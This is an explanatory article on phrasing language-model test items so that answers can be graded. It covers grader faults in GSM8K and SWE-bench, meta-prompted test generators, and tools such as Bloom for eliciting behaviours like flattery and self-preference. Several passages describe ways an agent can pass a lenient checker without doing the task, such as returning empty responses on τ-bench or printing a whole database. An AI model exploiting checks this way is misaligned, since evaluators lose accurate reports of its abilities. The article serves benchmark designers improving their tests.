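# How to Phrase Test Instructions for Language Models So That the Answers Can Be Checked

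## The tester, the model under test and the checker

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers, researchers and governments find out what a model can do largely through tests, in which they give it questions or tasks and grade its responses. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the simplest kind of test as a prompt, a response and some grading logic.

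The tester writes the instructions, the model under test responds to them, and the checker decides whether the response passes. The tester can be a person or, as is common, another language model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31.2% drew at least some of their material from a language model. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used as a proxy for some broader ability.) The checker can also be a person, but it is usually a program.

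Other writers use other names for these parts. Anthropic calls the checker a grader and a single question a task. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, calls a single question a test item. Both call one attempt at a question a trial.

### One question from start to finish

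GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and the question is how many dollars he paid in total. The popsicles come to $5 and the bars to $2, so the answer key, the stored correct answer, is 7.

The tester writes the prompt, which is all the text the model under test receives before it responds. Besides the question, a prompt may include a format instruction, such as a request to finish with "Answer: " and a number. Many tests also use a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the question and applies to the whole exchange.

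The model under test then builds its response piece by piece, picking each piece from a range of likely continuations. The temperature setting controls how random those picks are; at zero, the program should always pick the most likely continuation. Most models do better at arithmetic if they write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, asked for it from every model they tested except the "reasoning" models, which are already trained to do so.

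Suppose the model under test writes that the popsicles cost $5, the bars cost $2, and Peter therefore paid $7. Only one of these three numbers is the answer, and finding it in the response is called answer extraction. Programs often do this with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for, such as a dollar sign followed by digits. A cruder rule takes the last number in the response, which works here but fails when a model ends by repeating a number from the question.

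The checker then compares the extracted 7 with the key. They match, so the question scores 1; otherwise it would score 0. Exact comparison is the most common method. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, at least for part of the scoring, compared with 17.1% for judge models and 13.0% for human ratings. A judge model is a language model used as the checker, usually because correct answers can vary too much for a program to compare them with a stored string. The review stops at 2024, and the share of benchmarks using judge models has probably grown since.

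A judge model needs its own prompt. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate a web browser, gives its judge the task, one requirement to check, a log of every action and all the screenshots. The system prompt tells the judge to ignore every other requirement and to report failure if a website blocked the model under test. The judge replies with a short reason and a verdict, and a program turns the verdict into 1 or 0.

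The last step is arithmetic. Write x₁ for the score on the first question, x₂ for the second and so on up to N questions. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model under test got right:

accuracy = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

A leaderboard usually shows only that one figure, and readers cannot tell from it whether the model, the tester or the checker caused a 0.

### How a wrong score arises

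The popsicle question is an example of this. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examines how HELM, a public leaderboard, graded it. HELM accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The question gives prices to two decimal places, so a model that copied that format lost the point. The same grader also did not match "15.0" with "15", or "3 PM" with "15:00".

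The main problem on this leaderboard was that the grader marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form. Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions and judged about 30 invalid. Grading faults accounted for 93.3% of those, and ambiguous wording and wrong keys for 3.3% each. These proportions come from one grader on one benchmark, and a better grading program would fix most of the faults without any change to the questions. But a reader who checked only the questions and their keys would have missed nearly all of the faults, because they show up only when someone reads the responses.

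A checker cannot repair an ambiguous question. In another GSM8K problem, there are ten stalls with 20 cows each. Mr. Sylas buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls". The model must work out how many cows are in 8 of the stalls. If there are ten stalls, each gains 4 cows and eight of them hold 192. If there are twenty, each gains 2, and eight of the original stalls hold 176. The key contains only one number, so a model can reason soundly and still be marked wrong. Vendrow and colleagues class this as a contradiction in the question. They saw no simple way to fix most such questions, so they deleted them. From a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the key of just one. The popsicle question avoids a smaller ambiguity by ending with "in dollars". Without those words, a reply of 700, in cents, would be defensible.

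Sometimes the question is sound but the answer key is wrong. In SVAMP, a similar set of arithmetic problems, one problem describes 14 bags with an equal number of cookies, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in all. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The answer, 14, is given at the start of the problem, but the key is 2, the number of cookies in each bag. This fault not only adds noise but also biases the score against models that read carefully and toward models that just divide 28 by 14.

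Wrong answer keys also persist because benchmark makers seldom revisit their labels after release. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that some benchmarks had copied errors unchanged from older datasets. Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so auditors use models' results to choose which questions to inspect. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several strong models and inspected every question that at least one model answered differently from the key. This method cannot catch a wrong key if all the models agree with it.

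Truong and colleagues used a statistical signal instead. If a benchmark measures a single ability, success on each question should tend to go with success on the others and with a high overall score. Questions that break this pattern are suspect. Experts read the 50 questions that the signal ranked as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks, and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. The method can also flag a good question that calls for a different skill, because it assumes that the benchmark measures only one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used a related technique and found that 81% of flagged items were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

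Most of the faults so far take points away from correct answers, but a lenient checker gives points to incorrect ones. WebArena, an earlier benchmark of web tasks, asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The expected answer is 63 minutes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one model under test answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge model marked it correct.

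Simple programs can be lenient too. For some tasks, *Meta-Prompting* (Suzgun and Kalai, 2024) used a "soft match", which accepts any response that contains the correct answer. This rule would accept "$7.00". Applied literally to the popsicle question, it would also accept "$27", because it contains a 7.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026) compared three recent judge models with human annotators on 300 recorded attempts at web tasks. The judges agreed with the human label between 89.5% and 90.6% of the time, which is good enough for many purposes. But they differed on about one verdict in ten, and an overall agreement rate does not show whether the judges tended to pass or fail those attempts. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare any judge model with human judgements on a representative sample before relying on it.

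These errors matter more because they affect some models more than others, which can change the ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark's revision and second from the top afterwards.

### Reliability and validity

A checker that wrongly rejects "$7.00" will reject it every time, so a score can be repeatable and still be wrong. For this reason, psychologists distinguish reliability, the consistency of a test's scores when it is repeated, from validity, which is whether the test measures what its makers intend. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the standard view that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity.

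Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes three ways to repeat a test of a language model: running the same prompt again, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, and changing the model's settings or version. Rewording can change the results considerably (prompt sensitivity). Even at temperature zero, running the same prompt again can produce different outputs. Lin points to tiny rounding differences in the computation and to updates that providers make without notice, and NAAIMES adds that outputs can vary with how a provider batches requests.

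The practical remedy is to run each question several times. If a model solves the popsicle problem on three attempts out of four, a single run will record either 1 or 0, although the model's success rate is 0.75. Three runs will all succeed only about 42% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) observes that such repetition is easy because a model can be sampled many more times than a human respondent would tolerate. Yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

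Validity is harder to establish, because rerunning a test can't show it. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. Its makers also presented it as a probe of informal reasoning, but its validity for that purpose is less clear, since a model can fail a word problem by misreading it or making a multiplication error. So the same accuracy can be good evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) take a similar position in *EvalSafetyGap*, after surveying 373 studies. They say that a benchmark score supports an inference about an ability, but that the strength of this support depends on factors such as the wording of the prompt and the judge model used.

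Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable if it always or nearly always answers clear questions of some type correctly. "Reliable" means something different when it describes a test, so a reliable test can show that a model is unreliable in their sense.

### Two meanings of meta-prompting

When the tester is a language model, it needs instructions for writing tests, covering what to ask about, how to word the test instructions and what kind of answer a checker can handle. These instructions are a meta-prompt. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used meta-prompts to have one model devise tasks, instructions and scoring for another.

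Suzgun and Kalai used the name meta-prompting for something else, a method for solving problems. One copy of a model acts as a conductor, which breaks the problem into parts and writes an instruction for an "expert", a fresh copy of the same model that receives only what the conductor passes on. A program adds the expert's reply to the conductor's record, and the conductor then either consults another expert or gives a final answer between special markers. With GPT-4 and a tool for running Python code, the method beat plain prompting by 17.1% on average across tasks that ranged from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets.

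The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a model writes instructions for a model, and a search for the term turns up both. But in a test, Suzgun and Kalai's whole system, conductor and experts together, would take the place of the model under test. The conductor therefore writes instructions to help the expert get the problem right, while the tester writes them so that the checker can tell whether the model under test got it right.

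## How a model is instructed to write tests

Lu and colleagues' system, Automated Capability Discovery, repeats the cycle of task, attempt and score thousands of times. They published their prompts, so readers can see exactly what the tester receives and where a test can go wrong.

### Three functions

The tester has to write more than a question. Lu and colleagues require a short Python program in a simplified version of the METR Task Standard, a format for packaging tests as code. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The program defines a "task family", a group of similar tasks that measure one capability, and it has three functions:

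- `get_tasks` returns the data that differ from one task to the next. Each family contains two tasks.
- `get_instructions` puts those data into the text that the model under test will read.
- `score` takes the answer and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, with nothing in between. If the function crashes, the result is 0.

The two tasks in the simplest family use the messages "Hello, world!" and "Greetings, universe!". The model is instructed to repeat the message exactly. The scoring function removes any spaces from the ends of the answer and compares it with the original.

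For open-ended tasks, `score` can call a judge model with the instructions, the answer and a list of criteria. In one published family, the task is to write a short story of at least 200 words with a clear beginning, middle and end. The judge also checks the word count, although a program would do so more reliably. The tester is instructed to use the judge unless code would do the job better.

A practical advantage of this division is that the instructions and the scoring function draw on the same stored data, so changing the message also changes the answer key. But a tester can still write a scoring function that enforces a requirement missing from the instructions.

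Lu and colleagues themselves wrote one further instruction, which applies to every task. The model under test must reason first and then give its final answer after "Answer: ", and the checker receives only the text after that marker. This makes the answer easy to extract. However, the published prompts for the tester do not mention the rule, so a tester can write instructions that conflict with it.

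### From proposal to trial

The system keeps an archive of finished families, starting with trivial ones like the greeting task. In each round, the tester receives the full code of one family that the model under test passed, along with summaries of others, and proposes a new family. It must first write down its reasoning, such as why the capability is worth investigating and whether the model is likely to succeed.

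The tester then reviews its own draft up to five times. Between reviews, the model under test attempts the draft, and the tester uses the result to correct code that crashed or make an easy task harder. Only families that the tester marks as done move to the next stage.

The next step is a novelty filter. A program turns the description of the new family into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find the five closest families in the archive. GPT-4o compares these with the new family and decides whether it is "interestingly new". Finally, the model under test attempts the tasks five times, with a pass mark of 60%, and the result goes into the archive as either a capability or a failure.

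Some points in the self-review are mechanical, such as whether the code has syntax errors and whether the family contains exactly two tasks. Four others need judgement.

The tester should check that the instructions state the response format. If the popsicle question had asked for a whole number of dollars, fewer models would have written "$7.00".

The model must also make sure that the text does not give away or hint at the answer. Taken literally, this rule would exclude the "Hello, world!" family, which involves only copying the text, so the tester has to interpret the rule in light of what the task measures.

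Then the tester looks for ambiguity. This is probably the hardest check for it to do well, because the same model wrote the sentence and is likely to read it the same way again.

Lastly, it considers whether a model could pass in an unintended way, such as by listing every plausible answer when the scoring function accepts any response that contains the right one.

Lu and colleagues report no comparison of tests written with and without this review, so it's unclear how many faults it removes. Even so, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reuses the list almost word for word.

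### How good the tests were

In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, as both tester and model under test. The run cost about $450 and left 1,330 families in the archive. They then paid reviewers who had experience with language models to check tasks from the run, and these reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid.

The reviewers also decided whether each answer was correct, which allowed a comparison with the automated scores. The measure of agreement was F1. Write P for the share of the checker's passes that people also passed, and R for the share of people's passes that the checker also passed. Then

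F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The checker's F1 score was 0.86, and it passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones. A lenient checker can get a high F1 score when most answers are right. If people had passed 75% of the answers, a checker that passed everything would also have scored about 0.86.

The automated checker and the human reviewers agreed less on tasks that people rated very difficult. The automated pass rate hardly changed with difficulty, while the human pass rate fell steeply, which suggests that the checker accepted many wrong answers to hard questions. But the reviewers had at most two minutes per task, and few people can check advanced mathematics that quickly, so some of the disagreement may come from reviewers' mistakes. These figures all describe GPT-4o and are a poor guide to how well current models write tests.

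The choice of tester also changed the content of the test. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote tasks for GPT-4o, the archive grew to 2,873 families, many of them on abstract subjects such as quantum-inspired linguistics. GPT-4o passed more than 80% of the tasks on most of these subjects, but this result is hard to interpret because few people could say what a wrong answer would look like.

### What a failed task shows

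Lu and colleagues remind the tester in every round that a failure may mean either that the model could not solve the task or that the tester implemented it wrongly. Repeated attempts do not show which explanation is correct, as with the rejected "$7.00".

One of their featured failures is doubtful. GPT-4o was given the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." and told to reverse the words, then capitalize the first letter of each, then replace 'dog' with 'cat'. It answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The", apparently without making the last change. But by the third step 'dog' had become 'Dog', which a literal, case-sensitive replacement would leave alone. The verdict is defensible because most people would probably have written "Cat.", but GPT-4o's answer is defensible too.

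The "Answer: " rule probably explains another case, which Lu and colleagues list as a checking error. The task was to find the volume of a frustum (a cone with its top cut off) and give a detailed solution with all the steps. GPT-4o gave the correct volume, 490π/3 cubic units, but the judge failed it. Any working would have come before the "Answer: " marker, so the judge would have seen the answer without the required steps.

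Other failures are real. For example, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. Anyone can check the arithmetic in a few seconds, so this is much better evidence than the sentence about the dog.

A model can also pass a broken task. Lu and colleagues present one answer as a surprising success in spatial reasoning, where GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from three views. On a plain reading, the front view is 7 units tall, with a 4-unit square under a 3-unit triangle, but the side view is only 5 units tall, including its triangle, so no object can have both views. GPT-4o's answer passed even though it described a pyramid that was 3 units high from base to apex and 5 units high overall.

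Searching for surprises makes this problem worse. Lu and colleagues ask the tester for tasks that could reveal surprising failures, and a broken task is an easy way to get one. So someone needs to read the failures, and at least a sample of the passes, before reporting the results as facts about a model.

### Where a trustworthy key comes from

A model that writes both a question and its answer key can get both wrong. One remedy is to have a computer work out the key. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models set questions for one another over 50 rounds. Each question asks a model to predict the output of a piece of code. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, runs the code to produce the key, so the model that sets the question does not need to know the answer.

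The tester must also write nine different wrong options. It has three attempts per round, and after a failed attempt it is told why: the code did not run, there were too few options, or the question was too similar to an earlier one. The model under test receives the correct option and three of the nine wrong ones in random order. It answers repeatedly, with new selections, until the estimate of its accuracy is stable.

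Running a question's code gives a very reliable answer key for a narrow kind of question. Gould and colleagues treat a question as verifiable if its code runs without error. That check alone would accept a program that prints the time of day, which has no fixed answer. They also note that a model with a code interpreter can solve every question trivially.

A test with a correct answer key can still favor the model that wrote it. Gould and colleagues told the models writing the tests that they would earn points for correct answers, including answers to their own questions. When the analysis kept only questions that the model that wrote them could answer, models tended to do better than their rivals on the questions they had written. Claude Haiku 3.5 had no questions left in this analysis because it could not answer any of its own well enough.

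The other remedy is to give the tester information that the model under test lacks. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles for subjects such as history. The tester writes a question that a model could answer without the article, and takes the answer from the article. For other languages, the tester writes the question in English and a translation system translates it. In mathematics the two remedies overlap. The tester writes Python code along with the question, and the code's output becomes the answer key. The model under test has to answer without running code.

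With access to sources, a model can write questions that it could not answer without them. ChatGPT scored above 97% on an earlier benchmark that a model had written from memory, but about 60% on questions from Li and colleagues' system. That system also searches for topics on which models do badly, so access to sources may explain only part of the difference.

A question can be badly worded even when a source settles its answer. One example from Li and colleagues asks for the capital of the Tang dynasty, in the singular, but the answer key is "Chang'an and Luoyang". A model that names only Chang'an has done what the question asked, but it would fail if its answer had to match the key exactly.

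### Test generators from 2026

Newer systems combine these remedies and add more checking. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the tester reverses the usual order. It reads a textbook chapter, writes out the steps of a solution, and then writes a multiple-choice question that those steps answer. A second model checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. The two models come from different developers (Claude Opus 4.6 checks the work of Gemini 3.1 Pro), so they are less likely to make the same mistake.

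The tester then revises the wording in several further passes. In one, it adds any definition or figure that a reader without the chapter would need. In another, it deletes phrases such as "according to the chapter", which a tester can easily include by mistake when it has information the reader lacks. If a draft fails the final check, the tester receives a diagnosis and may repair the draft up to three times. Of 2,080 drafts, 1,890 passed on the first attempt and 116 passed after repair.

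Experts then solved a random sample of the questions, spending about 24 minutes on each. They found wrong answer keys in 3 of 100 questions on machine learning, none of 80 on corporate finance and none of 22 on personal finance. This is much stronger evidence than a two-minute survey, although with only 22 questions checked, the error rate for personal finance could still be above 10%.

*SWE-InfraBench* (2026) also checks the tests themselves. A model selects and hides a piece of working code from an existing project, then writes instructions for recreating it and tests to check the result. A program runs the tests on the hidden code, which is known to be correct, to catch any that wrongly reject it. Because this step can't catch tests that accept wrong code or reject a different correct solution, critic models and human experts also review the task.

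A tester limited to what a program can check may write narrow tests. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate a computer, the tester first proposes goals that a real user might have, without relying on the list of available checks. The system then matches each goal to a check and writes a new check where none exists.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well six models write test questions in fields such as computer science, mathematics and medicine. A filter removed questions that were malformed, ambiguous or had the wrong answer key. The share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. Skill at answering questions was only loosely related to skill at writing them, with a rank correlation of about 0.37.

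Zheng and colleagues also found that models that wrote more broken questions tended to write tests that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). They infer that many tests look hard because they are ambiguous or wrong. That is plausible, but the correlation is based on six models, and recalculating it from the published figures without GPT-5 mini gives only about −0.15.

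### A meta-prompt and its repair

An invented example shows how several faults can arise together. Suppose a developer gives a tester this meta-prompt:

> Write a difficult question about dates. Show the answer format, and include the correct answer so that a program can grade the response.

The tester might return this item:

> A library lends a book on 28 February for two weeks. On what date is it due? Show your working and give a date, for example 14 March.

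The key is "14 March", and the scoring function accepts any response that contains it.

The question is ambiguous because in a leap year the book is due on 13 March. The format example gives away the answer. A model can also pass by repeating the question or naming both dates, without solving anything. The item shows a format but doesn't require it, so a model that writes "March 14" fails. The request for working serves no purpose because the scoring function doesn't use the working.

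Most of this follows from what the developer left out. The meta-prompt asks for difficulty without naming the skill that should be difficult, and it asks for a correct answer without giving the tester a way to obtain one. A better version would be:

> Write one question that tests whether a model can add days to a date across the end of February. First write a Python program that computes the answer, and use its output as the answer key. Include every fact the program uses in the question. Ask for one answer in one format, and show the format with an example other than the correct answer. The scoring function reads only the text after "Answer: ", so don't require anything it can't check there. Then list any other answer a careful reader could defend, and any response that could pass without solving the problem. If you find either, rewrite the question.

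This could produce:

> A library lends a book on 28 February 2028, and it is due exactly 14 days later. On what date is it due? Reason first. Then write "Answer: " followed by the date as YYYY-MM-DD, for example 2031-07-05.

The key is now 2028-03-13, and the scoring function requires an exact match apart from spaces at the ends. Because 2028 is a leap year, a model that leaves out 29 February will answer 2028-03-14, so a reader can identify the mistake from that answer.

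Before using the item, the developer should run the scoring function on a few prepared answers. The key should pass, while 2028-03-14 and a response that gives both dates should fail. Comparing the program with the question also helps, because a program that counts the first day of the loan would compute the wrong key every time.

A single item measures little, even if it is sound. A model that treats every year as a leap year would get this one right. A second task in the same family could use 2027, which is not a leap year. The correct answer would be 2027-03-14, and that model would get it wrong.

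### Instructing a tester to look for a behaviour

No program can compute the key to a question such as whether a model flatters its users. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from Anthropic that turns the description of a behaviour into a set of test conversations. A researcher writes the description and can add transcripts as examples. Models then carry out four stages:

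1. Understanding: a model reads the description and examples, and explains what the test should measure and how the behaviour might appear.
2. Ideation: it writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt.
3. Rollout: it conducts the conversations, playing the user and any software tools, until the behaviour appears or the permitted number of turns runs out.
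4. Judgment: a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and another model summarizes the whole set.

The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. This share does not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter the behaviour, because the tester is trying to bring it out.

Gupta and colleagues had no answer key, so they checked whether the tests worked by using system prompts to give models ten unusual traits, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm over a conversation. They then compared each altered model with the ordinary version. The models that conducted and judged the conversations could not see those system prompts. With 50 conversations per model, the scores clearly separated the two versions on nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered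 one.

This is good evidence that the tool detects strong traits. But the altered models received the same description of the trait as the tester, so their behaviour closely matched what the tester was looking for. A trait that emerges by accident in training may be harder to detect.

The effect of example transcripts varied by test. They brought no noticeable improvement on the ten traits. In a test of whether models favour their own work when acting as a neutral judge, one example raised the scores and further examples added little. Without examples, the tester chose a different kind of scenario, which Gupta and colleagues consider equally valid but which drew out the bias less reliably. In a test of political bias, politically charged examples led the tester to write charged questions on both sides. Examples can therefore change the content of a test even when the description of the behaviour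 stays the same.

The results also depend on which model conducts the conversations. Gupta and colleagues had four models conduct conversations from the same scenarios, with the same judge. For the trait of growing enthusiasm, the altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, compared with about 6 points when the other three did. A researcher who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely present.

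A test's configuration can also change how it ranks models. Gupta and colleagues measured the consistency of the self-preference test's rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when the number of examples varied, but only 0.38 when the tester's reasoning effort varied. They therefore recommend publishing the full configuration with every result.

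The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed fairly well with human scores on 40 transcripts (rank correlation 0.86). Gupta and colleagues refined its instructions partly by studying Claude models' mistakes, which put other judges at a disadvantage in that comparison. They advise against using the tool to check objective facts, such as whether code works, or to run tests that must differ by exactly one word. They recommend Petri, another Anthropic tool, for open-ended searches without a chosen behaviour.

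The tester in *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) reads the code of the system under test, interviews the developer and searches for research on similar systems before it writes any tests. It then lists likely weaknesses and plays users who probe each one, making the conversations harder when the system does well and easier when it does badly. On a travel planner and a program that writes Wikipedia-style articles, a full run took 20 to 30 minutes, while a round with ten professional annotators took ten days, including scheduling.

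However, five of the ten annotators criticized the travel planner's tone, a problem the tester did not detect. Komoravolu and Mrini suggest that expectations about things like tone are hard to write down in advance as weaknesses to test.

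## What makes an answer checkable

Three conditions make an answer checkable, and the first version of the library question broke all of them:

1. The checker accepts every correct answer.
2. The checker rejects every wrong answer.
3. The instructions state everything that the checker enforces.

That question's scoring function rejected "March 14" and accepted a response that named both dates, and its instructions never required the date format.

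An answer is correct here if it is correct for the question as worded. If a question asks for a date as YYYY-MM-DD, "13 March 2028" is incorrect, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* treats a breach of a stated format as a true failure. A checker that enforces an unstated requirement will therefore usually reject correct answers. Unstated requirements still deserve a separate condition because the tester can fix them in two ways, by relaxing the checker or by adding the requirement to the instructions.

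A correct answer is not always checkable. GPT-4o gave the right volume for the frustum but didn't show the working that the judge expected. Formatting only helps the checker find the answer, which can still be wrong, as "Answer: 2028-03-14" is for the repaired library question.

A checkable answer can still fail to measure the intended ability. Shao, Chen and colleagues (*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, 2026) argue that a score supports a claim about an ability only if the model needed that ability to succeed. In one task they examined, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) had to discover a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted a published design, with no sign of having searched for one itself, and got full marks. The checker correctly accepted the design, but the result is poor evidence that the agent can make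 discoveries.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* makes a similar distinction in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Outcome validity, which is close to checkability, means that a passing result shows that the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark targets.

τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, shows how task validity can fail. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The checker counts them as successes if the agent leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses therefore passes them all without knowing any ticket rules. The checklist's developers applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in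 seven.

### Kinds of answer

Answers vary in how much judgement it takes to check them. An option letter is the easiest to check, because a program only has to compare one character. A good instruction is "Exactly one option is correct. Reply with its letter only." Problems arise when several options are correct and the instructions don't mention it. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,116 laboratory-science questions, requires the chosen options to match the key exactly. Under this rule, a model that finds two of three correct options scores the same as one that finds none, so the instructions should ask for every correct option.

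Exact string matching works well for names and codes. "Give the author's surname as the passage spells it" leaves little room for variation, whereas "Which country won?" could produce "USA" or "the United States". Searching the response for the expected answer avoids this problem, but "not Paris" contains "Paris", so the checklist advises developers to handle negation. In a few τ-bench tasks, the expected answer is text copied from the database, so an agent can pass by printing the whole database.

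A numerical answer needs a unit, a precision and a tolerance: "Give the mass of the powder in grams, to one decimal place. Answers within 0.2 g of the correct value pass." Han and colleagues use tolerances set by experts. A typical failure is a tolerance wide enough to hide a mistake. If the powder was weighed on a filter paper with a mass of 0.15 g, a model that doesn't subtract the mass of the paper will still pass.

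Symbolic expressions have many equivalent forms, such as 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2. Algebra software can subtract the answer from the key and test whether the difference is zero. But the software must be able to read the answer, so the instructions should specify the notation: "Write the derivative in terms of x, with * for multiplication and ^ for powers." *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* cites work by Kydlíček and Gandenberger, who found that unstated assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

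If the answer is a program, the checker runs it on chosen inputs, usually with unit tests, which are small pieces of code that call a function and check the result. The instructions must give every name that the unit tests use, as in "Write a function `add_days(date, n)` that returns the date n days later as YYYY-MM-DD." A common failure is testing too narrow a range of inputs. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, varied the values in its test data but not their shape or layout in memory, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

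Some tasks change a system instead of producing an answer to read, such as "Cancel order 4471, refund the original card and change nothing else." The checker compares the system's final state with a target state. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Matter of TASTE* that this accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the target. But the comparison has to cover the result itself, not just a sign of it. CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, counted one kind of database attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in a log, even if the database had never executed it. This inflated the agents' measured performance by 32.5%.

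Checking a free-text answer against a reference answer requires a checker that can recognize a paraphrase, usually a judge model. "In one sentence, name the main cause of the delay" works better than "Discuss the delay" because the judge has one fact to look for. A typical failure is a reference answer that contains more than the question asked for, as with the two capitals of the Tang dynasty. Judge models can be more accurate than programs even for short answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared the two on 240 replies to factual questions. The judge model agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of them, and a program that searched for accepted names agreed on 83.8%.

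Free text graded with a rubric is the hardest kind of answer to check. A rubric is a list of criteria that replaces the reference answer. For example, the instruction might be "Write a reply of at most 120 words that apologizes, gives the refund date and offers no discount." A program can count the words, and a judge can answer yes or no to each of the other points. Rubrics often fail because they include a criterion that two careful readers may apply differently, such as "professional tone", or one that is missing from the instructions.

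### Hard cases

"Name a prime number between 20 and 30" has two correct answers, 23 and 29. The tester can store both or ask for the smaller one. Instead of storing answers, the tester can also have a program check that the number is prime and lies in the range.

Checking a property is especially useful when there are too many correct answers to list. Suppose the question asks for a function whose derivative is 2x, and the key is x². The answer x² + 7 is also correct, but a comparison with the key would reject it because the two differ by 7. A program that differentiates the answer accepts both. However, the property must cover everything the task requires. If a model has to sort a list and the program only checks that the result is in ascending order, an empty list may pass. The program must also check that the result contains the original items.

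Rounding can make two answers defensible. Suppose a question asks for 100 miles in kilometres, to the nearest whole number. The exact conversion factor, 1.609344, gives 161, but the common approximation of 1.6 gives 160. The tester should either state the factor or allow a difference of 1 km. Leaving the unit out of the question is a worse fault, because 100, the distance in miles, would then be defensible too.

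A checker should accept a lucky guess because the answer is correct, but the guess can mislead readers about the model's ability. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time. It will answer three such questions correctly only 1 time in 64, so asking several related questions helps. A scoring rule that penalizes guessing also helps.

### Unstated requirements in coding benchmarks

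The best-documented cases where answers could not be checked reliably come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software. The model receives a description of the problem and the existing code. The checker then runs unit tests that the model never sees. These tests come from the original developers' fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them.

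OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a first attempt to remove flawed tasks from the SWE-bench coding benchmark. The company had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified description and 61.1% for unit tests that might reject valid solutions. These shares are probably too high, since one reviewer's objection was enough to flag a task.

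In one task, a user reports that a setting named `copy` has no effect. To pass, the model must add a warning that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the model can't see. OpenAI kept 500 tasks that had passed the review and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

Many faults remained. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

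- In 35.5% of the tasks, the unit tests demanded particular details of the solution and so rejected many working solutions.
- In 18.8%, they tested functions that the description had not requested.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

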